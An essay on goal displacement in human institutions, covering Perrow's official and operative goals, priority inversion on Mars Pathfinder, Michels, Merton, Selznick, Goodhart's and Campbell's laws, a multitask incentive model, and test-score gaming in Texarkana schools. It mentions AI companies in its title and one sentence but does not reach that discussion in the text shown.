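# When means displace ends in human institutions, and whether it is happening in AI companies

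## What does it mean for an institution's means to take over its ends?

Institutions adopt means to serve ends. A university, for example, exists partly to pass knowledge from teachers to students, and its teachers give grades to motivate students and show them how they are doing. But graduate schools and employers also look at the grades. A student can therefore gain more by buying an essay than by learning to write one, and a teacher who fears a lawsuit can gain more by giving a generous mark than an honest one. Kerr (1995), in *On the folly of rewarding A, while hoping for B*, described American universities in roughly this way, arguing that grades had become much more important to students than the knowledge behind them.

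Researchers have described similar reversals in political parties, charities, banks and space agencies. Critics now make the same charge against the companies that train the most capable AI models, some of which their founders set up in order to make AI safe. To judge any such charge, one needs a definition that an institution could in principle fail to meet. A means has taken over an end when three conditions hold:

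1. The institution has a stated end.
2. Its people adopted some means because they expected it to serve that end.
3. When the two conflict, the people in charge repeatedly decide for the means.

The third condition matters most. A means can take up nearly all of an institution's time and money without taking over its ends. A lifeboat service spends far more hours maintaining boats than rescuing people, and nobody should object to that. But maintenance would have taken over from rescue if the crews stayed ashore on rough nights to keep the boats in good condition.

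The word "repeatedly" also matters, because an institution can put its means first once in order to serve its end later. A hospital that closes a ward this year to avoid bankruptcy may treat more patients over the next ten years. It becomes plausible that the means have taken over when the later benefit never arrives and the managers keep making the same choice.

Whether means have displaced ends also depends on whose ends we consider. A balanced budget is the whole purpose of a hospital's finance office, but for the hospital it is a means. The finance staff can do exactly what their superiors asked while patients lose out. So the definition has to apply to the institution as a whole, and the decisions that count are those of people with the authority to overrule the finance office.

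When a means becomes an end in itself, sociologists call it goal displacement. The dictionary entry *goals-displacement* credits Robert Michels, who studied the German Social Democratic Party, with noticing it first. Robert Merton later described how it happens to rules.

### Official and operative goals

In 1961 the American sociologist Charles Perrow distinguished an organisation's official goals from its operative goals, which makes the definition usable. Official goals are the purposes stated in its charter, annual reports and public statements. Operative goals are "the ends sought through the actual operating policies of the organization", as quoted on the site Quotewise. Management students still learn a version of this distinction. OpenStax's *17.4 Goals or Outcome Statements* pairs official goals with "operational" ones, and gives "the school of first choice" as an official goal a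 university might have.

Perrow thought official goals were vague on purpose. They leave out how people are to choose among the many ways of pursuing a goal, and which goal comes first when there are several. Kerr gave a political example. "All Americans are entitled to health care" is an official goal that almost nobody will object to. The operative version has to specify where the money will come from and which other goals will go unfunded, and voters tend to punish candidates who are that frank. On this view, vagueness lets people who rank goals differently support the same statement.

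An institution's official goals can change more slowly than the goals it actually pursues. Perrow's 1963 study of a general hospital followed it as control passed from trustees to doctors and then to administrators. The hospital moved from serving poor Jewish patients towards serving middle-class patients, both Jewish and gentile. It also did more research relative to teaching and started programmes that competed with non-Jewish hospitals, something it had previously avoided. Its official statements changed only gradually and did not reflect most of these changes.

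An observer can learn how an institution ranks its goals by watching what it does when they conflict. Suppose an airline's mission statement names both safety and punctuality. On a clear day with sound aircraft, every flight leaves safely and on time, so even a year of such days wouldn't show which goal the airline puts first. But when a mechanic finds a part that may be faulty twenty minutes before departure, the duty manager has to choose. A few dozen such choices are better evidence of the airline's ranking than any number of mission statements.

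These choices are still imperfect evidence of priorities. Either option gives something up, and a manager who accepts a one-in-a-billion risk to save an hour has not ranked punctuality above safety in any sense that matters. Managers may also misjudge the risk or have no legal alternative. And an observer who picks the goal afterwards can make almost any pattern of behaviour fit one, which is a reason to say in advance which decisions would count as evidence.

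Perrow himself raised a further difficulty, which is that an organisation has many goals at once. *Theorizing about organizations* (2019), a discussion of his work, stresses how many different goals and purposes he saw in an organisation at any one time. Sales, engineering and finance may each be winning some of their conflicts and losing others, in which case speaking of "the" operative goal is a simplification, and sometimes a bad one.

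### Priority inversion in computing

Programmers call it priority inversion when something less important takes precedence over something more important, although nobody ranked them that way.

A computer that controls a machine usually has more tasks to run than processors to run them on. Programmers therefore give each task a priority, and a program called the scheduler always runs the highest-priority task that is ready, interrupting a lower-priority one if necessary. Some tasks share data, and two tasks that changed the same data at once could corrupt it, so a task has to take a lock before it uses the data and release the lock afterwards.

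Lampson and Redell (1980), in *Experience with Processes and Monitors in Mesa*, warned that locks of this kind could subvert the order that the priorities were meant to impose. Sha, Rajkumar and Lehoczky (1990), in *Priority Inheritance Protocols*, set out the case with three tasks:

1. The low-priority task takes the lock and starts working on the shared data.
2. The high-priority task becomes ready and interrupts it. The high-priority task then needs the same data, finds the lock taken, and has to wait.
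3. The low-priority task resumes, but before it finishes, a medium-priority task becomes ready. This task has no use for the shared data. It does outrank the low-priority task, so the scheduler runs it.
4. The high-priority task is now waiting for the low-priority task, which is waiting for the medium-priority one. If more medium-priority tasks arrive, the wait goes on.

Suppose the low-priority task needs two more milliseconds with the data, but medium-priority work runs for the next 200. The high-priority task then waits 202 milliseconds instead of two. A two-millisecond wait is normal when tasks share data safely. The problem is the extra 200 milliseconds, which Sha and colleagues call "uncontrolled" priority inversion because the delay has no fixed limit.

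The best-known case happened on Mars, where NASA's Pathfinder spacecraft landed on 4 July 1997. A few days later, soon after it started gathering weather data, its computer began to reset itself. *What really happened on Mars Rover Pathfinder* (Jones, 1997) spread the story among programmers by email. Glenn Reeves, who had led the spacecraft's software team, then gave a first-hand account in *What really happend on Mars?*

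Pathfinder's computer exchanged data with its instruments in a cycle that repeated eight times a second. One high-priority task distributed the newly received data. A task with even higher priority set up the next cycle and checked that the distribution had finished. The weather instrument's task had much lower priority than both. On the days the computer reset, the weather task took a lock inside the operating system's message service, and medium-priority tasks interrupted it before it could release the lock. The distribution task then needed the same lock and had to wait while more medium-priority tasks ran. The distribution was still unfinished when it was time to set up the next cycle, so the check raised an error that triggered a reset.

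Jones wrote that each reset lost data. Reeves, who was better placed to know, says that the data already collected survived and that the rest of that day's work was postponed to the next day. His team reproduced the fault in the laboratory in under 18 hours.

The cure was priority inheritance. While a low-priority task holds a lock that a higher-priority task is waiting for, it runs at the waiting task's priority, and it drops back once it releases the lock. Medium-priority tasks can no longer interrupt it, and the wait in the example above shrinks from 202 milliseconds to two. Sha and colleagues proved a general limit. If *n* lower-priority tasks and *m* locks can hold up a given task, it waits at most min(*n*, *m*) times, and each wait lasts no longer than one stretch of work under a lock. (The proof assumes that some other mechanism prevents deadlock, in which two tasks each hold a lock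 that the other needs. Basic priority inheritance does not prevent that.)

Inheritance solves the problem, but it makes medium-priority tasks wait for a task that officially ranks below them, and the bookkeeping takes processor time. Wind River, which supplied Pathfinder's operating system, had left inheritance off in the message service to make the service faster. Turning it on changed every lock of that type on the spacecraft, so the engineers tested for side effects before sending the change to Mars.

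### From schedulers to institutions

The term "priority inversion" is borrowed from computing and appears to have no established use for institutions. Organisational researchers say "goal displacement". Applied to an institution, priority inversion means a lasting pattern in which a means or other secondary concern takes precedence over the primary end when the two conflict.

The concept is worth borrowing because the same mechanism can operate in institutions. The institution's primary end corresponds to the high-priority task. The lock corresponds to a scarce resource that the end depends on, such as a budget, a test rig or a specialist's time, which is held by a minor department. Ordinary urgent business corresponds to the medium-priority tasks. Suppose a safety team needs a test rig that the maintenance department is using. The maintenance staff would finish by Thursday, but they keep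 being pulled away by customer requests, which outrank routine maintenance, and the safety test slips by a month. This happens even though each person followed a sensible local rule and no manager decided that customers came before safety.

Something similar can happen in a real company. *capturing resources*, an essay on how engineering organisations allocate support, describes how Uber's mobile engineering team could not get its development needs prioritised, although customers could reach Uber's product only through a mobile app. The reasons were mundane. Serious scaling problems took priority, and there was confusion about who should be hiring. This is one person's recollection, and according to the essay the details get murkier on inspection. The example still fits the pattern, because an outsider would have expected mobile development to be among Uber's top priorities.

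The analogy fails in an important way because an institution's own members dispute its priorities, and those priorities change, sometimes for good reasons. In the scheduler, a programmer assigns each task a fixed priority that anyone can look up, so whether an inversion has occurred is a matter of fact. Anyone who alleges an inversion in an institution must first establish what the ranking was, and the institution's defenders will often reply that the critic has the ranking wrong.

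That defence also applies to the Pathfinder engineers. They had seen the reset problem before landing, could not reproduce it, and ranked it below the entry and landing software. A critic could say that deadline pressure beat quality. Reeves replies: "We had our priorities right." A failed landing would have ended the mission, whereas the team had designed and tested the spacecraft to survive resets. He is defending his own team, but the reply is a good one, because the team rightly put the primary end first, and leaving the secondary problem until later turned out to delay some of the science.

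The analogy has a second gap. A medium-priority task in a computer gains nothing by holding up a high-priority one, and the scheduler's priority numbers stay the same throughout an inversion. But people have a stake in the outcome, so they can come to prefer the means, defend the arrangement that favours it, and rewrite the ranking to match. The analogy therefore fits a purpose that is stuck behind other business much better than one that people have stopped caring about. Temporarily treating the work of whoever holds the test rig as urgent will help in the first case but do very little in the second.

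### Incompetence, corruption and pretence

Three other things can produce the same bad decisions, and a critic has to rule them out.

One is plain incompetence. *Ends and Means in Planning* mentions a man who burned down his house to get the rats out of the cellar. He forgot another end, keeping his house, but he did not come to value fire for its own sake. Incompetent institutions make mistakes in every direction. If an airline's managers judge risk badly, they will ground sound aircraft about as readily as they let doubtful ones fly. Errors that nearly always favour the schedule need another explanation, especially if they continue after someone has pointed them out.

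Personal corruption also differs from inversion. A treasurer who diverts a charity's money into his own account breaks its rules and has to hide what he does, and the loss should stop when he leaves. In an inversion, the decisions are usually open, they follow procedure, and they may earn promotions for the people who make them, so a successor in the same post tends to decide the same way. The distinction is not always clear. The entry *goals-displacement* notes that the new goals frequently serve employees' interests, and leaders who protect their salaries through entirely proper votes are a borderline case.

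The hardest possibility to rule out is that the stated purpose was never sincere. Kerr lists hypocrisy among the causes of perverse rewards, because sometimes the person handing out the rewards was getting the behaviour he wanted all along. His example is judges who promise to be tough on crime in campaigns that defence attorneys largely fund. *Organizational dysfunction* (2017) makes a related point with the programmers' joke that a bug is really a feature. An arrangement that serves the public badly may work very well for the people who were in a position to design it.

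If the stated purpose was a pretence, the institution meets the first condition only in appearance, because it had no real end for the means to displace. Outsiders cannot read the founders' motives, which may have differed, but they can look for a time when the institution gave something up for its stated end, such as by turning down money or missing a deadline. If it once did so and later stopped, the purpose was probably real at first and then stopped guiding its decisions. If it never did, the record is harder to interpret, because a young institution may not have faced a serious conflict yet.

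## How did sociologists first explain the loss of an institution's purpose?

Between 1900 and the early 1960s, several sociologists tried to explain how an institution's purpose stops guiding its decisions, but they disagreed about the cause. Georg Simmel attributed it to a habit of mind, and Max Weber to the durability of organisation. Robert Michels attributed it to the position of leaders, and was the only one of them who claimed to have found a law. Robert Merton pointed to the way offices train and reward their staff, and Philip Selznick to what institutions give up to gain allies.

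### Simmel and Weber

The German sociologist Georg Simmel gave the most general explanation, in *The Philosophy of Money* (1900). People reach most goals through a chain of means. A farmer needs a plough to feed his family, iron to make the plough, and something to trade for the iron. Simmel thought that people cannot keep the whole chain in mind while they work on one link, and that they work better if they don't try. They focus on the next step, and in time they may come to value it for its own sake.

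Money is Simmel's extreme case, because it has no use of its own and can buy almost anything. A man who owns five ploughs and no field will soon notice his mistake, but a man who saves money with no plans for it may not, since he can always make plans later. The miser he describes goes further and enjoys having money so much that spending it would feel like a loss.

In Simmel's account, a means can replace an end even if nobody intends it or gains from it. But most people do spend their money, and Simmel doesn't say how to predict who will become a miser. Because he describes something that can happen to anyone, it is hard to think of an observation that would refute him.

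Max Weber, his friend and contemporary, described how means can displace ends without anyone confusing the two. In *The Protestant Ethic and the Spirit of Capitalism* (1904–05), he argued that Puritans treated disciplined work in a worldly occupation as a religious duty, and took success in it as a sign that God had chosen them. Because they also disapproved of luxury, they put their profits back into their businesses. Those businesses did well, and competitors had to adopt the same discipline or close. By Weber's day, he thought, competition was enough to keep the discipline going, even among business owners with no religious belief.

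Weber saw something similar in bureaucracy, by which he meant administration by trained, salaried officials who apply general rules within a hierarchy. These officials work quickly and precisely, and they don't need to believe in a cause to do their jobs or get paid. They will therefore work for almost anyone who takes control. An occupying army, for example, can often keep a country's tax offices open by replacing a few people at the top.

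Historians still argue about how much Protestantism contributed to capitalism, but Weber's general idea that institutions outlast the beliefs behind them doesn't depend on the answer. It describes only a tendency, because plenty of sects and political clubs collapse when their members lose faith. It should apply mainly where an organisation has other support, such as customers, taxes or an endowment. If organisations with such support disappeared as fast as the others once belief faded, Weber's explanation would be wrong.

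### Michels and the German Social Democrats

Robert Michels was an active member of the German Social Democratic Party (SPD) from 1902 to 1907, according to Jacobin's *Robert Michels Was a Flawed Theorist of Political Oligarchy* (2024). He made the party the main case in *Political Parties* (1911). The SPD was the largest socialist party in the world, and its official goals included equality and democracy. Michels reasoned that if a few leaders ended up running even this party, the same would probably happen in any large organisation.

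Michels, in the extracts reprinted as *Oligarchy* (1966), argues that a lone worker is defenceless against an employer, so workers have to organise. But ten thousand members cannot meet in one hall for every decision, so they send delegates. At first they control these delegates tightly. Italian farm workers' leagues required a four-fifths majority to elect a chief, and he could not open wage talks until every member had signed an authorisation. Some early English unions chose their delegates by lot.

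Such controls stop working when the job gets harder. Delegates had to know some law, write good letters and speak well in public, so they could no longer be chosen by lot. In 1906 the SPD opened a school in Berlin to train officials. Of the 141 students in Michels's figures, 52 were already experienced employees of the labour movement and 49 got jobs in it straight after the course. The other 40 went back to manual work, and he says that students who did not get a post tended to be discontented with the party.

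Salaried party officials are hard to replace, because they have learned the work and the other members have jobs of their own. Most members are also glad to leave the work to them. Michels estimated that only between a tenth and a thirtieth of a party's voters were enrolled members, and far fewer came to meetings regularly. Leaders who know they are hard to replace can win an argument by threatening to resign. In May 1906, 24 of the 27 socialist deputies in the Italian parliament resigned after a dispute with ordinary members over a general strike, and voters re-elected all but three of them.

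In the final step, the leaders use their position to preserve the party. A large party owns newspapers and buildings, and many people live on its wages. The German government had outlawed socialist organisations from 1878 to 1890 and could do so again. Leaders therefore had a lot to lose from confronting the state, and kept putting it off. In a chapter on why organisations turn conservative, Michels concluded that "from a means, organization becomes an end".

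Michels's iron law of oligarchy, "Who says organization, says oligarchy," is a different claim. It is about who rules, and it could be true even if the leaders stayed faithful to the party's purpose. Michels reports that the SPD's revolutionary wing wanted a strong central executive because it feared the influence of new members whose theoretical views it distrusted. If the revolutionaries were right, oligarchy would have protected the party's purpose from the new members.

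The party faced its hardest test in 1914. In 1907 the Socialist International, a federation of socialist parties that included the SPD, had resolved that its members should do all they could to prevent a war. The SPD was still holding mass meetings against war in the last week of July 1914. On 3 August its deputies met in private and voted 78 to 14 to approve the government's war borrowing. The next day the group supported it in parliament. Hugo Haase, a party chairman who had argued against it in private, read out the statement in favour.

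The English edition, *Political parties* (1915), adds a chapter on party life in wartime, in which Michels took the vote as confirmation that the party had sacrificed its principles to save itself. His view has some support, since at the end of July the leaders had sent Friedrich Ebert, the other chairman, to Zurich with party funds in case the government banned the party.

But the deputies had other reasons too. Many believed that Russia was about to invade, and that a victory for the tsar would be worse for German workers than a victory for the Kaiser. Many ordinary members agreed, so the deputies were not simply overriding them, though opponents of the war formed their own party in 1917. The SPD majority kept approving war credits until 1918, so this was more than a single lapse. But it is hard to say how much fear for the organisation contributed, because fear of Russia would have produced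 the same votes, at least until Russia left the war.

The SPD may also be an odd case to generalise from. Nettl (1965) emphasises in *The German Social Democratic Party 1890-1914 as a Political Model* that the party had a mass following but no access to power. The Kaiser chose the government whatever the election result, which left the party with little to work on besides its own growth.

### Testing the iron law

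Some early critics accepted Michels's facts but disputed his law of oligarchy. Michels (1914) answered several of them in the preface to *Les Partis Politiques*. A French socialist had written that oligarchy was a minor matter in French socialism, where suspicion reigned from top to bottom. The Marxist Konrad Haenisch admitted that the SPD had an oligarchy but blamed the class society in which the party had to work. Michels replied that the book already answered this objection.

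A more serious problem is that almost nothing could count as evidence against Michels's law. He holds that the masses rarely act except at their leaders' command. When miners in the Ruhr struck in 1905 against the wishes of their union leaders, he wrote that the leaders' earlier threats had misled the miners into expecting support. When leaders give way to their members, he calls it a precaution against younger rivals. Each explanation may be true, but if every revolt can be explained as a misunderstanding and every concession as a precaution, nothing that members or leaders do could refute the law. Testing it requires deciding beforehand what would refute it, such as a large organisation whose members regularly vote their leaders out.

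Seymour Martin Lipset, Martin Trow and James Coleman described such an organisation in *Union Democracy* (1956). The International Typographical Union, which represented printers in North America, had two permanent parties for decades. Both ran candidates for the top offices, and sitting presidents repeatedly lost. Lipset and his colleagues traced this to the printers' trade. Printers earned nearly as much as their officers, so a defeated president could return to the composing room without losing much income or standing. Many worked nights and spent their free time with other printers, in clubs where they learned to run meetings and argued about the union. The local branches were older than the national union and had kept much of their independence, which gave an opposition somewhere to organise.

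The printers' union is a counterexample to the iron law if the law covers every large organisation. Lipset, Trow and Coleman claimed little more than that, because few other unions had these conditions, and they expected small groups of officials to go on running most unions. Some of the conditions even fit what Michels wrote, since he thought that education and economic security helped members to control their leaders. Printers were among the best-paid and best-read manual workers of their time.

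The weaker claim that remains, which Jacobin also accepts, is that officials tend to gain control when they know much more than the members and would lose much more by leaving office. To refute it, one would need to find large organisations where both conditions hold and members still replace their leaders regularly.

The printers' case has less bearing on whether an institution keeps its purpose. A union exists mainly to serve its members, so if they control it, it will probably stay close to its purpose. Member control doesn't ensure the same for a party that exists to bring about socialism or a charity that exists to help outsiders.

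In a 1955 essay, the American sociologist Alvin Gouldner objected to the law on logical grounds. Michels ends his book by comparing democratic movements to waves that keep breaking on the same shoal. Gouldner replied that oligarchy can defeat democracy repeatedly only if people keep rebuilding democracy, so Michels would have needed an iron law of democracy as well.

### Merton on rules

Robert Merton, another American sociologist, moved the question from leaders to ordinary staff in his 1940 essay on bureaucracy and personality, reprinted in *Social Theory and Social Structure* (Merton, 1957). Weber had concentrated on what bureaucracies do well, but Merton argued that the features that make them efficient in general also make them fail in particular cases.

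An office that handles thousands of cases needs its staff to act predictably, so it trains them to follow rules and rewards them for it with a pension, regular pay rises and promotion by seniority. An official who bends a rule, even for a good reason, puts these rewards at risk. Merton adds that offices instil more devotion to duty than they need, much as engineers build a bridge to carry more than the expected load. Officials then become devoted to the rules instead of their purpose. This does little harm in ordinary cases, because the people who wrote the rules had those in mind. In a case that nobody foresaw, the official applies the rule anyway and defeats its purpose.

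For Merton, self-interest is only part of the explanation. Officials also take pride in their work and resent changes that outsiders impose. He finds the same pride in pickpockets, who enjoy mastering the technique of picking a left front trouser pocket despite the risk. Officials are also loyal to one another, and if a newly elected chief tries to dominate them, they may send him more documents than he can sign, let alone read.

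One of Merton's examples is Bernt Balchen, a Norwegian who piloted Admiral Byrd's flight over the South Pole. Balchen had declared in 1927 that he intended to become an American citizen, which required five years' continuous residence. The naturalisation bureau held that he had interrupted his residence by going to Antarctica, although he went with an American expedition, on a ship carrying the American flag, to a base on land under an American claim.

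This example is weaker than it looks. The bureau explained that treating the base as American soil would have meant taking a position on an international question, which it had no authority to do. A clerk who leaves territorial claims to diplomats is arguably serving the purpose of his rules. Merton also offers only illustrations like this one and does not compare offices systematically, so his essay shows at most that the sequence he describes can happen.

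### Why people keep to bad rules

Gouldner (1954), in *Patterns of Industrial Bureaucracy*, studied a gypsum mine and factory where a new manager had ended his predecessor's easy-going arrangements. Almost everyone ignored the ban on smoking except when the insurance company's inspector came. Managers and workers both took the safety rules seriously, because they had a say in them and could see their point. But they fought over the rules on absence, which management imposed on the workers. People's devotion to a rule thus depended a good deal on who had made it and whom it helped.

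The French sociologist Michel Crozier pressed the objection harder in *The Bureaucratic System of Organization* (1964), asking why people stick to a system that works badly. If rigid rules cause failures, and managers answer each failure with more rules, offices should get steadily worse. Yet many rigid offices are stable, which Merton had not explained.

Crozier, who studied a clerical agency and an industrial monopoly in France, argued that people keep to the rules because the rules protect them. If the rulebook fixes every task and seniority decides every promotion, a supervisor has few ways to favour or harm anyone. A clerk who follows instructions to the letter may know that the result is absurd, but he is safe from harsh treatment if it goes wrong. French public employees had not mistaken the rules for the purpose of their work, since they sometimes went on strike by obeying every rule,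 which brought the work almost to a halt.

Crozier also observed that many large private firms regulate work in petty detail with little of the effect Merton described. He thought the difference came from how people get ahead. An employee whose prospects depend on the standing of his own group benefits from treating that group's task as an end in itself. If his prospects depend on joining other groups, he benefits from showing that he understands the organisation's wider goals.

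Comparing offices could test the two explanations. If Merton is right, offices that train and reward their staff more strongly for keeping rules should show more goal displacement. If Crozier is right, goal displacement should vary among equally rule-bound offices, depending on how much protection staff need and how they win promotion. Crozier's evidence favours his view, but he concedes that it is limited because it comes mostly from two French organisations. Both causes could also work together, since a clerk may adopt a rule for protection and then grow attached to it.

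Neither Gouldner nor Crozier thought the outcome was inevitable. Gouldner, whom Crozier quotes, complained that some social scientists had given up "telling men how bureaucracy might be mitigated" and merely insisted that nobody could avoid it.

### Selznick and the Tennessee Valley Authority

An institution can also lose part of its purpose by bargaining with outsiders. The sociologist Philip Selznick described this in *TVA and the Grass Roots* (1949). Congress created the Tennessee Valley Authority in 1933 to control floods, improve navigation, generate electricity and develop a poor region of the American South. Local people might have treated a federal agency as an intruder, so the Authority promised to work through local institutions. In practice it ran much of its farm programme through the state agricultural colleges and their advisers, who had close ties to the American Farm Bureau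 Federation and its better-off farmers.

Selznick called this co-optation, which means bringing outsiders into an organisation's decisions to remove a threat to it. The colleges and their friends did defend the Authority politically, but they also changed its policy. The Authority had planned to buy wide strips of land around its reservoirs for conservation and public recreation, but it cut these purchases back under pressure from its farm experts. It also sided with the colleges against other federal agencies, including one that helped poor tenant farmers. Colleges for black farmers got almost no part in the programme.

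Whether a means displaced an end here depends on which end mattered most. Private power companies were fighting the Authority, and the allies it won through concessions on farm policy may have saved its electricity programme. The concessions may have been justified if electricity was the main purpose, but if the main purpose was to develop the valley for everyone who lived there, the Authority sacrificed a large part of it. The founding Act named several purposes but did not specify how much of one could be given up for another.

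Crozier reads Selznick as asking how people keep bureaucratic pressures partly under control. On this reading, co-optation restrained those pressures by giving outside interests a share in decisions, and a common TVA ideology restrained them by keeping staff loyal. Co-optation may therefore have helped hold the TVA together, even though it also changed the agency's farm policy.

Organisations often give people a seat on a committee and carry on as before, which is an obvious exception to the tendency Selznick described. He allowed for this by distinguishing between sharing real power with groups that already have some and sharing only the appearance of it with everyone else. If he is right, policy should move towards partners who could do the organisation serious harm, such as a charity's main funders, and hardly at all towards partners who could not. In the Tennessee Valley, the colleges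 and the Farm Bureau could have damaged the Authority in Congress, and they got a great deal. Tenant farmers had no such influence and got very little.

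## How do measures and rewards replace the goal they stand for?

Merton's officials clung to rules, but many institutions direct their staff with numbers. A school cannot observe how well its pupils will reason at thirty, so it tests them at fifteen. The test score is a proxy, a measurable quantity that stands in for a goal that is hard to measure. When little depends on the score, it may be quite a good proxy, because the usual way to raise it is to teach well. Once pay, budgets or jobs depend on it, people have a reason to look for other ways to raise it.

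### Goodhart, Campbell and Kerr

Charles Goodhart, an economist at the Bank of England, met the problem in monetary policy. Economists had found fairly stable relationships between the quantity of money in an economy and things like spending and interest rates. Central banks hoped to use these relationships to control inflation by holding the growth of money to a target. In the 1970s the relationships broke down. Goodhart recalls in *Goodhart's Law* (2018) that he would have expected some decline anyway, given the oil shock and the property bust, but that the breakdown seemed worst in the quantities central banks had chosen as targets. At a 1975 conference in Sydney he remarked, in what he meant as a throwaway line, that any statistical regularity "will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it for control purposes".

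For example, from late 1973 the Bank of England at times penalised banks whose interest-bearing deposits grew too fast. The banks responded partly by guaranteeing bills that companies then sold to other investors, which they could do without fraud. The companies still got their money, but the lending no longer appeared in the official figures, so credit slowed less than the figures suggested. The old relationship between the figures and actual credit reflected how banks behaved when nobody was trying to control deposit growth, and the penalties changed that behaviour.

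The version people usually quote, "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure", comes from the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern, writing about British universities in 1997. It is broader than Goodhart's remark and probably false as a universal law, since some targets work.

In 1976, the American psychologist Donald Campbell argued that the more heavily officials rely on a social statistic, the more pressure there will be to corrupt it, and the more it will distort the work it is supposed to monitor. Police clearance rates, meaning the share of crimes that a department solves, show both kinds of damage. A department under pressure to raise its rate can fail to record complaints it is unlikely to solve, which makes the statistic less accurate. It can also get a burglar a lighter sentence in return for confessing to other burglaries. The sociologist Jerome Skolnick, whose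 research Campbell used, believed that many burglars confessed to crimes they had not committed. This practice damages the work of the courts as well, because burglars who admit to more crimes serve less time.

Campbell conceded that his evidence was mostly anecdotal, but one of his comparisons is suggestive. In Chicago, officials took elaborate precautions against election fraud and very few against census fraud, yet people trusted the census more, and Campbell thought they were right to. Jobs and money depended on votes, but very little had depended on census figures, so hardly anyone had a reason to falsify them.

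Steven Kerr's "On the Folly of Rewarding A, While Hoping for B" (1975) is about rewards more than statistics. Besides students and their grades, Kerr compared American soldiers in two wars. Soldiers in the Second World War went home when the war ended, so they could get home sooner by helping to win it. Soldiers in Vietnam went home after a fixed tour of duty, so they did better by avoiding risk until their date came up. The wars differed in so many other ways that the comparison cannot show how much the rule mattered. Kerr thought managers reward the wrong things partly because they are fond of simple, quantifiable standards, and partly because some good work is hard to see.

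His remedy was to find out what the organisation currently rewards and change it. Two later replies argued that this asked too much of reward systems. *On the Wisdom of Rewarding A While Hoping for B* (1994) objects that an organisation cannot be the only source of its members' goodness, and that expecting it to be demeans them. *On the folly of hoping for A* (2008) complains that accounting researchers later reduced rewards to incentive pay, as though measuring and paying were enough. Both have a point, since many teachers grade honestly although nobody rewards them for it, and a theory that leaves those teachers out will misdescribe schools.

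### A model with two tasks

Kerr's remedy is also hard to apply when nobody can measure B. Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991), in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, showed that a bonus for the measurable part of a job can then be worse than no bonus. They discussed a dispute over paying teachers bonuses for test results. Supporters expected teachers to work harder, while opponents expected them to stop encouraging curiosity and teaching clear writing so they could drill whatever was on the test.

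The model assumes that people don't mind working up to a point and need extra pay only to go beyond it. It also assumes that how tired they get depends only on their total work. Suppose a teacher spends *t*₁ hours a week on basic skills, which a test measures, and *t*₂ hours on reasoning, which it doesn't. She is happy to work 10 hours in total. To make up for any hours beyond that, she needs extra pay equal to half the square of their number, so she needs 2 units for two extra hours and 8 for four. The benefit to the school is √(*t*₁ × *t*₂), so both tasks are essential and an even split is best.

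On a fixed wage she has no reason to prefer one task over the other, so she divides her time as the school asks. Five hours on each gives a benefit of √(5 × 5) = 5.

Now the school adds a bonus of *b* for every hour on basic skills. Moving an hour from reasoning to basic skills takes no extra effort and earns her *b*, so she moves all her reasoning hours. She also works longer, stopping at 10 + *b* hours, when the burden of one more hour would equal the bonus. With a bonus of 2, she spends 12 hours on basic skills and none on reasoning. The school pays her 24 in bonuses and gets a benefit of √(12 × 0) = 0. Even with a bonus of 0.01, she works 10.01 hours, all on basic skills, and the benefit is again 0.

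The benefit falls to zero only because of the assumptions. If the teacher cares about her pupils, she may give up part of the bonus to keep teaching them to reason. Suppose she moves three of her five reasoning hours and works no longer than before. The benefit is then √(8 × 2) = 4, down from 5. If the school could get by without reasoning lessons, the bonus might be worth paying.

Holmstrom and Milgrom proved the general point for a home-repair contractor. Suppose an essential part of his work can't be measured, and his pay is a fixed wage plus or minus an amount proportional to the measured result. The best such contract sets that amount to zero, even if he is indifferent to financial risk. They were trying to explain why so many contracts pay fixed wages although bonuses clearly change what people do, and the evidence they cite fits. Burger King and McDonald's franchisees paid at most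 10% of sales in royalties and kept the rest, while managers of near-identical company-owned restaurants typically got no explicit bonus for sales or profit. In the model, a manager with a strong bonus would neglect the restaurant's long-term value, which belongs to the company, while a franchisee with a similarly strong incentive would still protect that value because he owns it.

One cure is to measure the unmeasured task too. If the school could measure reasoning as well as it measures basic skills, it could pay a bonus of 0.5 an hour on both tasks. The teacher would work 10.5 hours and split them evenly if the school asked. The benefit would rise to 5.25, while the cost of effort would rise by only 0.125. The school could also divide the job between two teachers, paying one a bonus to drill basic skills and the other a fixed wage to teach reasoning.

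In many jobs, some parts of the work are easier to judge than others. Schedule pressure at NASA is a problem partly because dates are easier to check than margins of safety. A dentist's patients can judge her manner more easily than her fillings. Syracuse University's *Learning from Service Experience Ratings* (2026) examines whether customer surveys lead staff to favour visible friendliness over technical quality.

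### Mistaking the measure for the goal

In Holmstrom and Milgrom's model, the teacher knows that the school wants reasoning taught but neglects it because of the bonus. People can also lose sight of the difference between a goal and its proxy. Accounting researchers call this surrogation. For example, a manager who uses a satisfaction survey to track a strategy of winning customers' loyalty may come to think that the strategy is to raise the survey score.

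*Lost in Translation* (Choi, Hecht and Tayler, 2012) found in two experiments that managers paid on a single measure of a strategic aim were more likely to act as though the measure were the aim than managers paid on several measures of it. The researchers had predicted this from the psychological theory of attribute substitution, which holds that people who face a hard question often answer an easier one without noticing. For example, a manager trying to judge whether customers are loyal might pay attention only to last month's score. When several measures move in different directions, the substitution is easier to notice.

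The same three researchers then looked at whether involving managers in strategy would reduce surrogation. In *Strategy Selection, Surrogation, and Strategic Performance Measurement Systems* (2013) they report that managers who chose the strategy surrogated less, but that deliberating about it had no such effect. This surprised them, because deliberation is a large part of choosing. If the finding holds outside the laboratory, the consultations that many firms run before announcing a decision will do little to keep staff focused on its purpose.

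A later experiment in *Surrogation* found that a measure could produce the effect even when no pay was attached to it. The experiment also supported the idea that keeping the goal and the measure separate takes mental effort. A firm that abolishes bonuses but keeps posting a weekly chart of the measure might therefore solve only part of its problem.

I would not rely too heavily on laboratory experiments here. A real manager has years to find out that a score misleads, and she meets angry customers who can correct her. But she also has years to build a career on the score, and it isn't obvious which influence matters more.

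A person who deliberately games a number knows that it differs from the goal, has a reason to hide the gap, and is likely to stop when the reward stops. A person who surrogates doesn't see the gap, so he will talk openly about the number and may keep chasing it after the reward has gone.

### Test scores in Texas

Schools offer some of the clearest evidence of gaming, because outsiders can check who took a test and what the teachers taught. Around 1970 the schools of Texarkana, on the Texas-Arkansas border, hired private contractors to teach children who had fallen behind, and agreed to pay them according to each child's gain in test scores. An outside evaluator discovered that the contractors were teaching the answers to the final test. The contractors replied that the goal agreed in their contract was a higher score on that test.

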